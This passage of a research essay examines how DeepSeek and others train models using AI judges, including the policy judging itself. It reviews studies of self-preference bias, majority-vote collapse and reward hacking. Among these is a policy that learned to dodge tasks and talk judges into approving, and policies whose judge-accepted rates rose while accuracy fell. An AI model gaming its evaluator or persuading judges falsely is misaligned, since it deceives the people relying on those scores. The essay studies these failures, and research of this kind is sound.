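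The rewards also matter more in V3.2 than they did in V3. Post-training took less than 0.2% of V3's GPU hours, while DeepSeek says that V3.2's post-training compute budget was more than 10% of the compute used for pre-training.

With V4, DeepSeek made the policy the judge for tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company no longer uses reward models that output only a number. Reinforcement learning trains one network both to answer and to judge, using rubric-guided data and a "minimal" set of human annotations. V4 thus combines V3's self-judgment with the kind of training DeepSeek had tried on its separate judge, DeepSeek-GRM.

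The released V4 model learns from these judgments indirectly. DeepSeek first trains specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using reinforcement learning at this stage. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists give to each next token.

DeepSeek claims that combining the two roles results in "highly robust scoring", but *DeepSeek-V4* includes no measurement of the judge, such as its accuracy on a test like RewardBench or a comparison with the older kind of reward model. In the paper's comparison of Chinese creative writing, V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on quality 77.5% of the time. On the hardest prompts, it lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 45.9% to 52.0%. A good judge could have contributed to these results, but so could V4-Pro's much larger size and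 new training data.

DeepSeek also does not explain how the judge itself is rewarded. If the reward depends only on the final verdict, V4's reasons may have become less sound even as its verdicts improved, as Wang and colleagues found with other judges.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "not stated" means that the developer's account of the training leaves the point open.

| System | Who writes the criteria | Are they public? | Who judges | Does the judge change during training? | How judgments become rewards | Where people remain |
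|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Anthropic's researchers | Yes | A separate language model | No | They train a preference model, which scores answers | Helpfulness labels, principles, some prompts |
| RLAIF (2023) | Google's researchers | Yes | A PaLM 2 model | No | They train a reward model, or serve directly as scores | Judging instructions, final evaluation |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) | Researchers at Meta and New York University | Yes | The policy | Yes, after each round | Best and worst answers form training pairs | Example answers, rankings behind the judging examples |
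| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Not stated | No | A trained reward model, and V3 by voting | Not stated | Reward model gives a score; use of votes not stated | Checks on some fine-tuning data |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI, including its data team | Core and anti-hacking rubrics | The policy | Yes, using checkable tasks | Paired comparisons produce a ranking | Rubrics for particular instructions |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Not stated | No | A generative reward model | Not stated | Scores under a rubric for each prompt | Not stated |
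| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Not stated | No | The policy | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Rubric-guided evaluation; details not stated | A small set of annotations |

Yuan and colleagues, Moonshot, and DeepSeek in V4 all make the policy its own judge, but they still use some human rankings, rubrics or annotations to guide the judging.

DeepSeek calls V3's method constitutional AI, and the name fits the second stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers under written principles and the judgments guide reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek reports no stage in which V3 criticises and revises its answers, and V3 judges its own work, whereas Anthropic usually used a separate model for the comparisons. "RLAIF with a constitution" would describe the method more exactly.

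A more serious difference is that DeepSeek has not published its principles. Bai and colleagues wanted to replace tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody could summarise, with a short list that anyone could read. DeepSeek can steer V3 with a private constitution, but outsiders cannot see the direction. Bai and colleagues also used "constitution" in a looser sense, arguing that every developer has to choose some principles for its models, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". V3's constitution fits that sense, but it lacks the transparency that was one of the original aims of Constitutional AI.

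## The risks of letting a model judge its own answers

When a model scores its own answers, the same weights produce errors in both the answers and the scores, and training can reinforce both. DeepSeek doesn't report testing V3's self-voting for this problem. The closest evidence comes from R1, because DeepSeek trained R1's reward model on V3's judgments. Most other experiments use different and much smaller models, so they show what could go wrong with V3's design but don't measure how much went wrong in V3 itself.

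### Preference for its own answers

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. But a model may favour its own summaries because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a model gives its own answers with independent reference judgments, and counts only the difference as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified a further problem. A model's wrong answers come mostly from questions it finds hard, and on those questions it may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. The researchers therefore measured

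$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over a better one. If a judge backs its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer to the same question 45% of the time, only the remaining 5 points count as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The effect reversed on the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 favored its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the correction. Written reasoning before the verdict did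 not reliably reduce the bias, and it seemed to increase it in the Qwen models. V3 was one of the reference judges, but the main results include no figure for V3 judging itself.

Two other studies reached different conclusions about how much bias remains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant self-preference after allowing for quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own work furthest above that of others, but nearly every other judge also ranked its work among the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did, even after the researchers allowed for the order of the answers and the judge's general leniency. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. The judges seem to respond to something in the text, so hiding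 the author's name does little to prevent the bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or code passes a test, so taste played no part. It counted how often a judge passed an answer that had failed. On code, most of the 12 judges made this mistake significantly more often for their own answers than for those of unrelated models. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often, but it judged 97% of all criteria correctly, and when errors are this rare, a large ratio can easily arise. On written instructions, 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The bias was worst when judges compared two answers directly. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias without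 eliminating it, a protection that repeated votes from V3 alone do not offer.

These studies matter less for training than they may seem to. In GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the policy. If the judge adds a bonus b to everything the policy writes, the group's mean also rises by b, and the advantages stay the same:

$$\frac{(r_i + b) - (\mu + b)}{\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If V3 favored all its own answers equally, that would distort a ranking of different models but would not affect V3's training. A preference that varies within the group is the danger. If V3 gives higher scores to the answers most typical of its own style, training will make that style more common. Comparisons between models do not directly measure this kind of preference.

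### Answers that exploit the judge

DeepSeek became cautious about rewards given by models soon after V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 and later revised for *Nature*, the company used only rules to reward correct reasoning because it had observed that neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it found that longer use might lead to reward hacking.

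The supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which a policy was trained with R1's helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward rose while the policy's score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek interprets this as reward hacking caused by biases in the reward model. The experiment shows that a rising reward doesn't rule out a loss of ability, but the reward model was meant to measure helpfulness, and the policy might have become more helpful while losing some of its programming skill. Human ratings of the answers would have helped to settle whether it did, but DeepSeek reports none for this experiment.

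The same stage of training produced large gains on open-ended tests. The table compares R1 with the last intermediate checkpoint before it.

| Benchmark | Scored by | Before | R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.6 | 92.3 | +16.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | Tests | 44.8 | 53.3 | +8.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Rules | 78.1 | 83.3 | +5.2 |
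| MATH-500 | Known answers | 95.4 | 97.3 | +1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Tests | 64.6 | 65.9 | +1.3 |

The two largest gains are on the two tests that a model scores. The preference rewards could have produced this pattern by making R1 more helpful or by teaching it to please model judges. V3 labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt. If V3 and GPT-4 Turbo share a weakness as judges, answers that exploit it would get both a higher reward and a higher test score. The improvement on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, suggests that some of the progress was real, though the rule-based rewards used in the same stage may explain part of that improvement.

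*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. The researchers treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some with reasoning before scoring and some without. They then used the judges to train policies with GRPO. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges followed the familiar pattern, in which the reward kept rising but the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose.

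But when the researchers read the answers, they found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training. On the creative-writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several leading models. The researchers had already added a rule against such manipulation to the judge's prompt.

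The study is also relevant to the RewardBench scores that DeepSeek cites as evidence of V3's judgment. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, yet they produced very different policies. The answers in a fixed test were not optimised against the judge, so the test cannot show how accurately the judge will score answers from a policy that has learned to exploit its weaknesses.

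Mathematics makes it possible to measure the deception exactly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems. A judge with fixed weights received each problem and solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy before training and after 150 steps.

| Source of reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
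|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| True answers | 61% → 65% | – |

The judge in the first row is the closest of the four to self-judgment, because it is the same size as the policy and comes from the same family. By the end it accepted almost every answer, while accuracy fell by 18 points. Even the largest judge could accept a wrong answer when the working was fluent. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

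One remedy is a better judge. *SeekJudge* (2026) tested reward models for agents that operate a computer and checked their verdicts against rules. With the reward model CUAJudge, the proportion of attempts judged successful rose by 30.1 percentage points in 75 training steps, but the proportion that passed the rules rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the study's own reward model, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two copies of the policy instead argue before a weaker judge whose weights stay fixed.

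Training against a model judge does not always lead to exploitation. *DRT* (2026) had judges from two other model families rescore answers from the start, middle and end of a 200-step run. Their scores stayed closely correlated with the training judge's, so the policy had apparently not learned tricks that worked on that judge alone. These judges could compare each answer with reference reasoning, which is not available for creative writing. The check would also miss a trick that fools every judge, and tricks can transfer between judges, as with the policy that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

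### Errors that agreement reinforces

Many of V3's errors as a judge recur from vote to vote, so voting confirms them. Researchers have tested what happens when training rewards agreement. They took questions with known answers, withheld those answers, and rewarded each attempt that matched the policy's most common answer. V3's votes are judgments of an answer, not attempts at a question, but a shared error can win the vote in both methods.

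For example, a policy might attempt a question eight times, answering 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once. If the correct answer is 15, a majority-vote reward still gives 1 to each answer of 12 and 0 to the rest. GRPO then gives each 12 an advantage of +1 and each correct answer an advantage of −1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

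Letting a model judge its own answers can work well for a while, because a capable model's most common answer is often right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on majority votes matched training on true answers for two sets of maths problems. For a third set, DAPO, performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then declined. The paper recommends stopping early, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when.

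*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 0 to both a problem about a sugar solution and an unrelated one about a spinning wheel. Its working for the sugar problem contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams. Because all its attempts agreed on 0, they all received full reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so the policy had no way out of this state.

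*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers that is settled early in training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) confirms that wrong majorities cause much of the harm. When the researchers used the true answers to find these majorities and reduce their influence, the collapse became much milder. But a wrong vote on one question need not spoil training as a whole. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can track verified ones. It looks for the explanation in whole batches of questions, where errors may largely cancel if they do not push the policy in a common direction. V3's errors would therefore be more harmful if they came from a consistent preference, such as one for long answers, than if they varied from question to question.

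*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote to choose an answer and a formal proof to decide whether to reward it. The policy attempts each maths problem eight times. The system then translates the problem and the most common answer into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and searches for a proof that the answer is correct. If it finds one, every attempt that gave this answer earns a reward of 1.

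If the system finds no proof, it rewards the most common of the other answers. In the example above, each 15 would earn about +0.09, the lone 20 about −0.25, and each 12 almost nothing. The correct answer benefits here because it was the second most common, and a wrong answer in that position would benefit just as much.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability.

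| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on true answers. With majority voting, accuracy did not collapse here, but the model soon gave nearly the same answer every time. JURY-RL kept the answers varied.

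One result is a reason for caution about JURY-RL's advantage over majority voting. The researchers also tested a version that rewards the majority answer even when no proof is found. According to their formula, this reward is identical to plain majority voting, but the version scored 34.2 on the largest model, against 41.4 for majority voting. Unless the implementation differed from the formula, this 7-point gap reflects variation between training runs, and it is larger than JURY-RL's advantage.

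The proof check also makes mistakes. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model in the same role. The errors come from translating the problem into Lean, not from checking the proof. The larger obstacle for V3 is that there is no equivalent check for the open-ended questions it votes on.

V3's short post-training may have partly protected it from such problems. It took about an eighth as many GPU hours as the training of R1. DeepSeek does not report the number of steps, so it is unclear whether V3 trained long enough for the problems to develop.

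### A judge that changes with the policy

If V3 judges with its latest weights, every update changes both the policy and the judge. An update that makes the policy more likely to open with a compliment to the user might also make the judge more tolerant of compliments, so that the next round rewards them more. A judge with fixed weights would at least keep the same standard. DeepSeek does not say which kind of judge V3 used, but the judge in *DeepSeek-V4* changes with the policy.

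But a fixed judge may become less accurate as the policy's answers change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents updating the judge alongside the policy as a remedy, though it warns that the two may settle into a new and less visible form of reward hacking.

The main argument for a shared network is that a model that reasons better should also judge better. Some researchers also argue that reward hacking gets worse when the policy becomes more capable than its judge, so the judge must improve along with the policy. Wang compared this explanation with a simpler one, that the judge's own skill matters most. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the policy fooled the judge sooner when the judge had a larger lead over the policy, which contradicts the idea that the lead protects the judge. Among judges from one family, the larger ones were also fooled less. The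 experiment had only 12 combinations of policy and judge, too few to formally separate the two explanations, and it hardly tested judges weaker than the policy. If skill matters most, updating the judge helps only when the update makes it better at judging.

Some direct evidence suggests that models can judge themselves adequately. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers scored nearly as well on four open-ended benchmarks as policies trained with much larger judges. *DRACO* (2026) reported less favourable results. It replayed the judging requests from a training run, sent each to the policy as it stood one step earlier, and compared the replies with GPT-5.4's. The policy did well at only one of the judge's three tasks, but it answered without reasoning first, and the comparison measured agreement with GPT-5.4 rather than correctness.

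Neither comparison isolates the effect of letting the judge change. That would require two runs from the same starting model, one judged by a frozen copy and the other by the current policy, with people or rules evaluating the results.

Rubrics might limit the drift, because the written criteria stay the same even if the judge reads them differently over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's role further. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model only extracts the answer from the policy's response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not given the correct answer, so it cannot copy it by mistake. A judge scores only the criteria that no program can check, and success on minor criteria cannot make up for failing an essential one.

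Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model this way for 1,000 steps. Across 15 benchmarks, it scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than the same model rewarded only for its final answers. But they saved the model every 100 steps and reported the best version, so the result doesn't show that the reward remained reliable to the end. Their judge was also trained separately in advance, unlike V4's.

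In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the reward rose on new questions as well as on the training questions, which suggests that the policy had not merely memorised them. However, the same judge scored both sets, so a policy that had learned to fool the judge could have produced the same rise. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet compared the judge's scores with those of people or other judges.
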